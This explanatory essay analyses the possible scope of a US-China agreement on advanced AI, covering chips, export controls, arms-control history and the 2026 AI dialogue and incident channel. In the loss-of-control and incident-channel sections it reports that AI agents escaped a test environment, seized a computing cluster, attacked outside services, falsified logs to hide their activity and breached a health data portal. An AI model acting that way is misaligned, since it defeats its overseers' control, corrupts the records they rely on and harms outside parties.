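# The scope of international AI agreements: enabling conditions or economic drivers

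## What an international agreement on advanced AI would have to settle

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit governments to common duties or limits on the most capable AI systems, such as caps on the computing power that goes into a system, tests required before release, and bans on certain uses. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state or company may build. Proposals range from a channel for reporting accidents to a worldwide halt. Most start with the United States and China, whose presidents agreed in May 2026 to set up an official AI dialogue, the first in two years according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter analysis of their summit.

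### Frontier models and the chips behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights. An automated process called training adjusts these weights using vast amounts of data to improve the model's output. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies publish their weights for download (open-weight models), while others keep them private and sell access (closed models).

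Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, a single H100 would need about 250 years to train the model, and 3,000 of them would need about a month. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into large data centers with very fast connections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put this year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2% of US economic output.

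Few firms can make such chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC depends on machines from the United States and its allies, as the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of those machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and does not ship them to China.

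China's main alternative is Huawei, whose chips come from the Chinese foundry SMIC. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate that only 26% of the chips SMIC makes on its 7-nanometer process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that, taking quality and quantity together, Huawei produces roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

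### How far apart the United States and China are

The size of the American lead depends on what one measures. The newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put it at 93 days on December 3. Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a general index of capability. This compares open-weight with closed models, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the leading Chinese model, so the figure also measures how far China is behind. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. It grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so any single figure depends partly on the date it was taken.

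Other measures give longer gaps. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and placed it about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many test results into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

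Moonshot's July model was far behind the best models at hacking this summer. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes asked it to write working attacks on 41 known software flaws. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a much smaller difference of 2.7%. The number comes from Arena, a site where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) put the top American model at 1,503 points there in March and the top Chinese model at 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By the usual conversion, a 39-point lead means that voters would pick the American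 model in about 56% of pairings. The votes give some indication of which chat answers people prefer, but very little of whether a model can break into a network.

So a lead of three to eight months is a fair estimate for publicly released models. It may not hold for unreleased ones, since, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The lead in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a wide margin of error (36,000 to 141,000). Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from sales data which chips filled them. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,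 has about 14 times as much computing power.

Heffernan summarizes an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much training compute as China. That advantage alone should produce a lead of some 13 months, but the analysis found a lead of 6.5 months and attributed the difference to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), but Beijing rejects the accusation.

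### The dangers that proposals aim at

One worry is that non-state groups, such as criminals or terrorists, could use AI to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. In tests, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models, but it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company's network would be harder to break into. Still, Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

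Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it in time. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress describes the incident in a 2026 report on automated AI research. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over much of the internet. This is his own extrapolation, but he runs Anthropic and sees its unreleased models. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and regard human extinction as a plausible result of AI that surpasses people at every mental task. They argue that training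 shapes a model's behavior without letting anyone set its goals directly, and that a mistake with such a system might be impossible to correct.

AI could lead to military escalation even without terrorists or rogue systems. If one country's AI capability threatened a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival might be tempted to strike first for fear of losing the ability to strike back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, also raises the possibility that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack.

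The pace of AI development makes these questions harder to settle. AI systems already write much of the code and run many of the experiments that go into their successors, so each improvement can make the next one come sooner. The Institute for Progress found good evidence that this automation is advancing but, as of August 2026, mixed evidence that it had sped up progress overall. Amodei, however, says a drastic acceleration began that summer. If he is right, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than diplomats normally negotiate, and a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does today.

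### Forms of agreement and the choices in each

The loosest form is a technical dialogue, in which officials and scientists compare how they test models, settle on common terms or practice responding to an accident together, without taking on any obligations. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its talks with Beijing this way, to draft joint guidelines for periods of very rapid AI progress and to prepare verification methods.

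A political understanding goes a step further because leaders commit themselves publicly, though international law does not bind them. The United States and China reached one in late 2024 on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. A binding treaty creates legal obligations, usually with a way to verify compliance. Looser agreements are quicker to reach but easier to abandon, and they can lead to stricter ones. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes extending the 2024 understanding to other nuclear powers and working out more detailed rules under it.

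The drafters of any agreement must decide who joins, what it covers, how to verify and enforce compliance, and how parties can leave, even if they decide not to specify one of these. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is at the strict end of the range and shows what each decision involves.

The parties to the agreement would be the United States and China at first, and eventually nearly every state. The argument for including more than one country is that others would catch up with a country that paused alone. By one estimate, a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

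The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 used, and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP. Because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same amount of compute, it would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence.

To verify compliance, the parties would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to data centers. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Enforcement would range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a project that threatened to produce superintelligence.

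Exit clauses deserve more attention than they get. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. By Raschka's measure, the entire American lead in AI is about three months.

### Export controls

One existing policy, export controls, bears on all these choices. These are national rules that restrict what companies may sell abroad, and since 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, out of China. They are a trade measure because they reduce American and allied firms' sales and push Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers. Washington also adjusts them to limit a rival's AI. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, on conditions that include independent testing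 in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on China's access to chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million H200s in a year would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies can get around the export controls by renting chips in foreign data centers. ServerNews cites a forecast that this remote access will grow from the equivalent of one million H100s this year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. RAND argued in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that controls raise costs and slow a whole industry without blocking any particular training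 run, and events since then are consistent with that. China now has its own controls. From October 16, 2026, exporters of some AI technologies, including open-weight models, must register first, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

### Two answers on scope

Trade is therefore already an issue when negotiators take up AI, and they have to decide whether the agreement should deal with it. The agreement could cover only what is needed to build or use a dangerous system, such as very large training runs, large stocks of chips and the release of untested models. Tariffs, market access and the wider rivalry between the two powers would then be left to other talks or not negotiated at all. Alternatively, the agreement could also include obligations that address why companies and governments are rushing, because companies are chasing revenue and market share and each government fears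 that the other will gain a decisive lead.

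## Enabling conditions and economic drivers: definitions and hard cases

An enabling condition is something a state, company or criminal must have to build or use a dangerous AI system, such as a large stock of chips or a copy of a model's weights. An economic driver is a commercial or trade-related reason to build or release advanced AI quickly, such as market share, export revenue or investors' expectations. A strategic driver is a military or political reason to do the same, such as fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead. The obligations in a narrow agreement cover only enabling conditions or specified dangerous uses, while those in a broad agreement also cover the drivers.

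A shopkeeper who burns down his own shop for the insurance needs fuel, which is an enabling condition, and wants the payout, which is an economic driver. Rationing fuel would remove the means and canceling the policy would remove the motive, while a law against arson forbids the act but leaves both in place. Rationing would also inconvenience every driver in town, unlike the other two remedies. Restricting AI chips raises the same problem, because most of their uses are as innocent as most uses of gasoline.

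### Two tests

Negotiators can sort most proposals by imagining that one thing disappears and everything else stays the same. Under the capability test, that thing is an enabling condition if people would still have their motives for the dangerous act but no one could do it. Under the motive test, it is a driver if people could still do the act but no one would.

Without the chips for a very large training run, a company could not train the next frontier model, however much it wanted to. If it had the chips but its investors stopped expecting any revenue, it would probably cancel the run, although a government that wanted the model for its army might pay for it instead.

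It is rarely clear whether something is an enabling condition, because other means can substitute for it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which their draft treaty would allow with approval, could produce what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. A single invention can reduce the requirement faster. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut it about sevenfold. Compute is therefore still an enabling condition, but the amount needed keeps shrinking, so a fixed limit in a treaty becomes less effective every year unless the treaty also slows research.

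One motive can also substitute for another. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would go on without him. He would still have that reason if he lost every customer, but he might not if he believed everyone else was observing a halt. A negotiator therefore learns more from the tests by asking how long removing a condition or driver would delay the act, and who would still be able or willing to do it.

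### Bans on a use

An agreement can also forbid one particular use without addressing means or motives. The 2024 understanding between the United States and China on keeping nuclear weapons under human control does this, and neither country gave up any chips or models under it. The older Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits states from using lasers specifically designed to blind people and from transferring them to anyone. As Scher and colleagues point out, it is not meant to prevent anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident.

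A ban on a particular use requires states to give up little, since everyone keeps the technology for other purposes. But other states may learn of a breach only after it has happened, or after they find out what a machine is for. A limit on means takes effect earlier, and inspectors can check it by counting chips instead of guessing at intentions, but it also stops a lot of harmless work.

What an agreement should cover depends on the danger. A government decides whether an AI system may launch a missile, so a ban on that use applies to the people who make the decision. Criminals who use a model to break into a network are already breaking the law, so another prohibition would add little. With loss of control, there may be no decision to forbid, because the system does something nobody chose.

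Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so their draft presumes that any unauthorized development above its quantitative limits is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer says.

### Hard cases

AI chips are both an input to AI development and a traded good. Training a frontier model requires them, and the revenue from selling them gives chipmakers most of their reason to produce so many. It is therefore more useful to classify an agreement's clauses than the objects they cover. For example, a cap on the number of chips a party may run without inspectors addresses an enabling condition, while a promise to let Nvidia sell freely in China, or Huawei in Europe, addresses an economic driver.

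A clause about chips needs exact boundaries, but no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues therefore count total computing capacity and memory. Their rules cover any group of chips above 16 H100 equivalents if the chips sit in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second or work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this threshold.

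At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about four years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so this limit supports the ban on the largest runs fairly well. It does much less to protect the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, at which a developer must ask for approval, because the same chips could finish a run of that size in about two weeks.

Export controls are a hard case because they restrict a rival's means while giving it a stronger reason to build its own industry. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes them as strategic logic that governments impose on commerce, and argues that whether AI counts as an economic or a security matter depends partly on how politicians frame it. Max is right about the labels, and negotiators will no doubt argue about them. But the capability test does not depend on the labels, because a data center needs chips to train models however governments classify AI.

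Open-weight release enables misuse and is also a commercial strategy. A criminal group that cannot train a model can run one that someone else has published. The group might instead steal a model or trick a closed one into helping, which Scher and colleagues call relatively easy, but publication removes several obstacles at once.

A company that trails its competitors may publish its model weights to win users it could not win with a paid service. An agreement could weaken that motive by opening foreign markets to the company's paid products. But researchers and hobbyists with no product to sell would still publish, and one release makes a model permanently available. In this case, a rule about the release itself looks more dependable than a rule about the reasons for it. Such a rule cannot affect weights that are already public. A treaty can at most limit what people add to them, and the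 draft by Scher and colleagues would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones.

Automated AI research only partly meets the capability test, because human researchers could still build a dangerous system without it, though more slowly. But if the danger is that AI progress outpaces safety work and diplomacy, automation is an enabling condition. It can also undermine other limits, since automated researchers might find algorithms that make up for missing hardware.

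Automated AI research can also motivate other governments. A government that believes its rival's AI is rapidly improving itself has a reason to hurry, even if the belief is false. A limit on automated research therefore restricts the means of developing AI, but it can also weaken the strategic driver, provided each side can see that the other is complying.

Whether a data center subsidy is an enabling condition or an economic driver depends on the country. The biggest American technology companies would probably build most of their computing clusters without public money. For them a subsidy is an economic driver, because it raises the return on something they can already afford. Where private investors would not finance a cluster, the same subsidy is an enabling condition. A common ceiling on subsidies could therefore constrain one party to an agreement much more than another. It would also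 apply to data centers that do nothing dangerous.

The remaining case is distillation, or training on a rival's outputs. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation has roughly halved the American lead, it is an enabling condition for keeping pace, but not for building dangerous AI, which the leading developers do without copying anyone.

For the company whose model is copied, distillation is mainly a commercial harm, and a clause against it would resemble an intellectual property rule. Distillation's effect on the race is hard to predict. Copying lowers the profit from being first, which should make heavy investment less attractive, but it also shortens the lead and leaves less time for caution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly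 dangerous. If that holds for AI, a ban on distillation would make the race safer by widening the gap. The trailing state would be worse off and would presumably want something in return.

### Sample clauses

The table sorts possible clauses by what they act on. Those marked as illustrations are invented.

| Sample clause | Target | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Enabling condition | Scher and colleagues |
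| Clusters above 16 H100 equivalents only in monitored facilities | Enabling condition | Scher and colleagues |
| No AI chip exports to states outside the agreement | Enabling condition | Scher and colleagues |
| No publication of weights before a model passes an agreed test | Enabling condition (of misuse) | Illustration |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Dangerous use | US-China understanding of 2024 |
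| No AI-run attacks on another party's power grid | Dangerous use | Illustration |
| A ceiling on subsidies for frontier data centers | Economic driver; an enabling condition where private money is scarce | Illustration |
| Access to foreign markets for AI companies that complete agreed tests before release | Economic driver | Illustration |
| A share for every party in the benefits of approved frontier systems | Strategic driver, since coming second would cost less | Illustration |
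| Lower farm tariffs in exchange for signing | None: an inducement | Illustration |
| Economic sanctions after a violation | None: a penalty | Scher and colleagues |

### Three roles of trade

Trade can be something an agreement regulates, an incentive to join it or a penalty for breaking its rules. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses trade in all three ways. Parties would control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. They could also offer reluctant governments access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions for violations. The agreement would still be narrow, because none of its obligations concerns market share, investors or the wider rivalry between the United States and China.

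People arguing over scope often confuse these roles. Suppose one official wants to keep trade out of an AI treaty and another replies that China will not sign without trade concessions. They may not disagree, because the first may be talking about what the treaty regulates and the second about what China would want in return for signing. Chip controls already make AI a trade issue, but this shows only that one traded good is an enabling condition, which is no reason to negotiate over unrelated goods such as soybeans.

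Not every trade concession targets an economic driver. A lower tariff on soybeans, for example, fails the motive test because it would give no one less reason to build AI fast. A deal that exchanged farm tariffs for compute limits would be issue linkage, in which a concession on one issue depends on conduct on another. The concession might well persuade a country to sign, but it would not change the commercial pressure on AI companies.

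Sanctions weaken the motive to cheat by penalizing violations, but they don't change why a party wanted the forbidden system in the first place. They also work better on some parties than on others. The lawyer Louis Sohn, writing in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), expected strict economic sanctions to be enough against a small state but thought they might be useless against a superpower. In that case, he thought the other parties would have to threaten to cancel the treaty.

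### Whether arms cause conflict or conflict causes arms

Diplomats had a similar argument about weapons after the First World War. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, believed that the arms race had made the war inevitable. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that the peacemakers of 1919 agreed with him and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. If they were right, a treaty that limits weapons removes a cause of war, and countries can settle the disputes that led them to arm later.

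Salvador de Madariaga, who had directed the disarmament section of the League's secretariat, concluded instead that cutting weapons would fail on its own. According to The Spectator's *The Real Problem of Disarmament* (1929), a review of his book *Disarmament*, he traced the subject to two lines of thought. The idea that arms cause wars leads to a direct or technical method, which is to cut the weapons. The idea that wars cause arms leads to an indirect or political method, which is to build institutions that settle disputes, so that states need fewer weapons.

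His evidence was the disarmament conferences he had attended. The Spectator's *A Peace Symposium* (1929), which discusses one of his lectures, notes that governments would sometimes reduce their forces in absolute terms but never relative to their rivals. Italy would accept any level of arms, provided it stayed equal to the most heavily armed nation in Europe. Because of these attitudes, governments continued to compete at each conference.

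Madariaga made this point with a fable at Geneva in 1932, after the Soviet foreign minister had proposed total disarmament. TIME's *The Bear's Plan* retells it. The lion wants to abolish talons, the tiger tusks, and the elephant claws and jaws, and then the bear proposes to abolish everything except the embrace.

The fable also applies to AI treaties, even narrow ones, because each item on a seemingly technical list of enabling conditions favors some countries over others. A cap on compute takes the most from the country with the most chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their draft. A ban on open weights or distillation would take more from China.

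War can start without an evenly matched arms race, as it did after the democracies failed to keep up with German and Japanese rearmament in the 1930s. This seemed to refute Grey, but weapons may still make war more likely in other cases. By the 1960s, the main writers on the subject had stopped treating the two explanations as rivals.

Hedley Bull published *The Control of the Arms Race* in 1961. Krepon (2012), in *Hedley Bull*, quotes him as saying that arms races generally arise from political conflicts and subside with them, and that no arms control system will start or last unless certain political conditions hold. This view is close to Madariaga's. But Bull added that some kinds, levels and deployments of weapons make a decision to go to war more likely than others do, so it matters which weapons the parties to a conflict have.

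Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave more weight to that second point in *Strategy and Arms Control*, also from 1961. In the definition reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), arms control rests on interests that enemies share: avoiding a war neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. None of this requires them to settle their quarrel. Schelling added in his own article for Daedalus that arms control does not require trust either, and he called the state of military technology a main determinant of the likelihood of war.

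Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even a peaceful government may attack if striking first gives a large advantage and both governments think war is likely, because it expects to be attacked otherwise. In this case, the weapons create the motive to attack. Replacing them with forces that can survive a first strike removes much of that motive, even though the two governments dislike each other as much as before.

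Historical evidence supports both sides. Jervis observes that the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas, so a limit on how a weapon is used can hold even during extreme political conflict, although he allows that miscalculation may have helped. He also notes that arms control made unprecedented progress only when the Soviet system liberalized under Gorbachev, and he credits this internal change more than clever proposals or new technology. This liberalization is good evidence for Bull's political conditions, but it is a single case.

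Whether a narrow AI agreement could calm a race depends on how closely AI resembles a weapon that rewards the first strike. If automated research would give the winner a lead that nobody could overturn, the technology itself creates much of the strategic pressure to race, and a verified limit on it would relieve that pressure even between hostile governments. If companies are hurrying mainly for revenue, the old debate over arms control offers less help, because missile builders were not competing for a mass market.

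### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

American officials again faced the choice between means and motives in 1946, this time over nuclear energy. Consultants under David Lilienthal wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious first idea, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors.

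The consultants' main reasons were political, social and organizational. If nations could develop atomic energy and promised only not to make bombs, every government would suspect its rivals of cheating, and that suspicion would be a strong incentive to cheat. The technology made this worse because much of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what each nation intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as accounts and instruments. They expected serious friction wherever so many foreigners did such work.

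So they proposed that an international agency own and mine all uranium and run the reactors that could supply bombs, while nations kept the activities that posed no such risk. Opening a mine would then be a violation, whatever the miner wanted the ore for, and would give other governments an early and unambiguous warning. The presumption in the draft by Scher and colleagues works the same way, since a training run above the limit is a violation whatever the developer wanted the model for.

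The plan is hard to classify as addressing either means or drivers. Its obligations all concern means, namely ore, reactors and separation plants. Yet the plan identifies national rivalry as the heart of the problem, and its obligations were chosen to remove that rivalry from at least the dangerous part of the field. If no nation may mine uranium, nations have no need to race each other for the mines. A treaty with narrow obligations can therefore have ambitious aims about motives, and people can favor narrow limits without thinking that motives are unimportant.

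The United States presented a version of the plan to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it and it never took effect. Hatz reports one explanation, that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Other scholars she reviews also blame early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

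Proposals for AI usually treat chips as the counterpart to uranium, as do several of the works that Hatz reviews. Both are physical, scarce and hard to produce without anyone noticing. But the consultants' confidence rested on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and they saw no prospect of that changing. If atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron, they wrote, control would be vastly more difficult. Controlling AI becomes a little harder in a similar way whenever a better algorithm reduces the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

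A finished model also differs from a bomb because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Controlling chips therefore limits how many frontier models developers can train but not how many copies of a published one exist, whereas controlling the mines would have limited the number of bombs. According to Hatz, critics of the analogy have also pointed out that AI is digital and hard to detect, that companies rather than governments develop most of it, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

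The 1946 consultants would also have recognized a weak point in current proposals. Scher and colleagues would leave chips with their owners, under inspection, so that people could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would have to tell whether a cluster was running an old model or training a new one, much as inspectors at a national reactor would have had to tell what the plutonium was for. An international agency that owned the clusters would avoid some of this difficulty, and Hatz describes work by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives this idea. But it would require governments and companies to hand over far more than anyone asked of them in 1946.

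How much a limit on an enabling condition affects the wider economy depends largely on that condition's commercial value. The consultants saw an advantage in uranium and thorium having "only a restricted commercial significance" at the time. Few companies stood to lose money if an international agency took over the mines, so planners could largely ignore trade when deciding how to control the means of making bombs. AI chips are among the most valuable goods in the world economy, so any serious limit on them is also a large intervention in a market.

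## What governments have put on the agenda and kept off it

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The US delegation, mainly technical experts, wanted to compare how the two countries manage the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese delegation, mainly diplomats, wanted to discuss US export controls on chips. The Americans had announced beforehand that they would not negotiate over those controls, so the Chinese delegation objected to them and the matter went no further.

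The two teams came prepared to discuss different subjects. One team's model testers could not promise to relax a chip rule, and the other's diplomats, who handled relations with Washington, had little to add on how to test a model. The governments published separate accounts afterward.

The one concrete result of that period came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks for the agreement. That may overstate their role, because the agreement left out everything the two delegations had disagreed about. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

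### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit, which the Trump administration presented mainly as a business success. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named upcoming talks on AI "protocols" as one of the three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

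Bessent also gave the fullest public description of the AI talks, saying they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks but did not say what they would cover. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests that Beijing was open to a wider range of topics.

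A serious agreement to keep AI away from criminals would have to limit open-weight models. Those limits would hurt China more than the United States, even though the aim sounds like one that any two governments could share.

As a finance minister, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is an unusual choice to lead talks on AI risk. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that he took a more active role after banks warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send each other money. Coming to the subject this way, he would naturally think of cyberattacks first.

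He was already running economic talks with Beijing. In July, ahead of Xi's return visit, he and Chinese officials discussed how to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). A source familiar with the talks complained to Axios that China was trying to deter "lawful U.S. national security actions", which presumably include export controls, and said Washington had repeatedly raised this in the trade talks. So the dispute that American experts would not negotiate over in Geneva seems to have moved into the trade talks.

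### Washington, September 2026

Neither Bessent nor Trump sounded ready to compromise on AI before Xi arrived. Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic at the summit, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

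The summit still produced a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue also covers ordinary AI. Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" in a different sense in their draft treaty.

Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one refers instead to a China-US AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry told reporters that it respected the American wording but did not say it would adopt it, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Apart from the name, the two texts are nearly identical. Both commit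 the governments to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up the incident channel. Using different names does no harm in a dialogue, but a treaty would need a single definition of what it regulates.

Both governments announced the AI items together with trade deals. China described the AI items as part of an eight-point consensus that also included a trade council and tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. The American list included coal purchases and two pandas for a US zoo. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

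After the announcement, each subject went to its own forum. The Board of Trade is to identify $30 billion worth of non-sensitive goods in each direction for lower tariffs. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that the Board of Investment is to deal with market access for American companies and more predictable treatment for Chinese ones. AI chips have no obvious place in this arrangement. They are among the most sensitive traded goods, so the tariff cuts presumably exclude them, and neither government mentioned them when it announced the AI dialogue.

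American officials also limited the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it must not drift toward global governance, Stan reported. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, which is a broader aim than an incident channel, but he publicly set no numbers or deadlines for it.

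### The incident channel

The United States proposed the channel at talks before the summit, where Bessent's team suggested that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reported that Bessent had earlier stressed the need for more transparency between the two leading AI powers. As Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what one government would have to tell the other, so it is premature to compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, as some people have.

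Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA that before the two governments could notify each other of serious AI incidents, each would need a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report them. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably have to assign technical staff to the job.

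The threshold will determine how much the channel covers. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

These two thresholds would have applied differently to the breakout of OpenAI's models in July, when nearly 700 agents got into the platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo's threshold would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have, because the damage was small. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That breach might not have met either threshold, because it happened in a third country and caused no reported physical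 or economic harm.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government may well report an accident, if only to keep its rival from mistaking it for an attack. It is very unlikely to announce its own attack, though it might use the channel to ask about someone else's.

Even reporting accidents affects the rivalry between the two countries, because a useful report on an escaped model would tell a competitor something about what the laboratory's unreleased systems can do. Triolo expects that the channel could still be useful in tense periods, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

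### A speech and a chip rule

On November 10, Bessent addressed the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Most of the speech was about trade, and Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) focused mainly on that. But Bessent also described the AI dialogue in more detail than before. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

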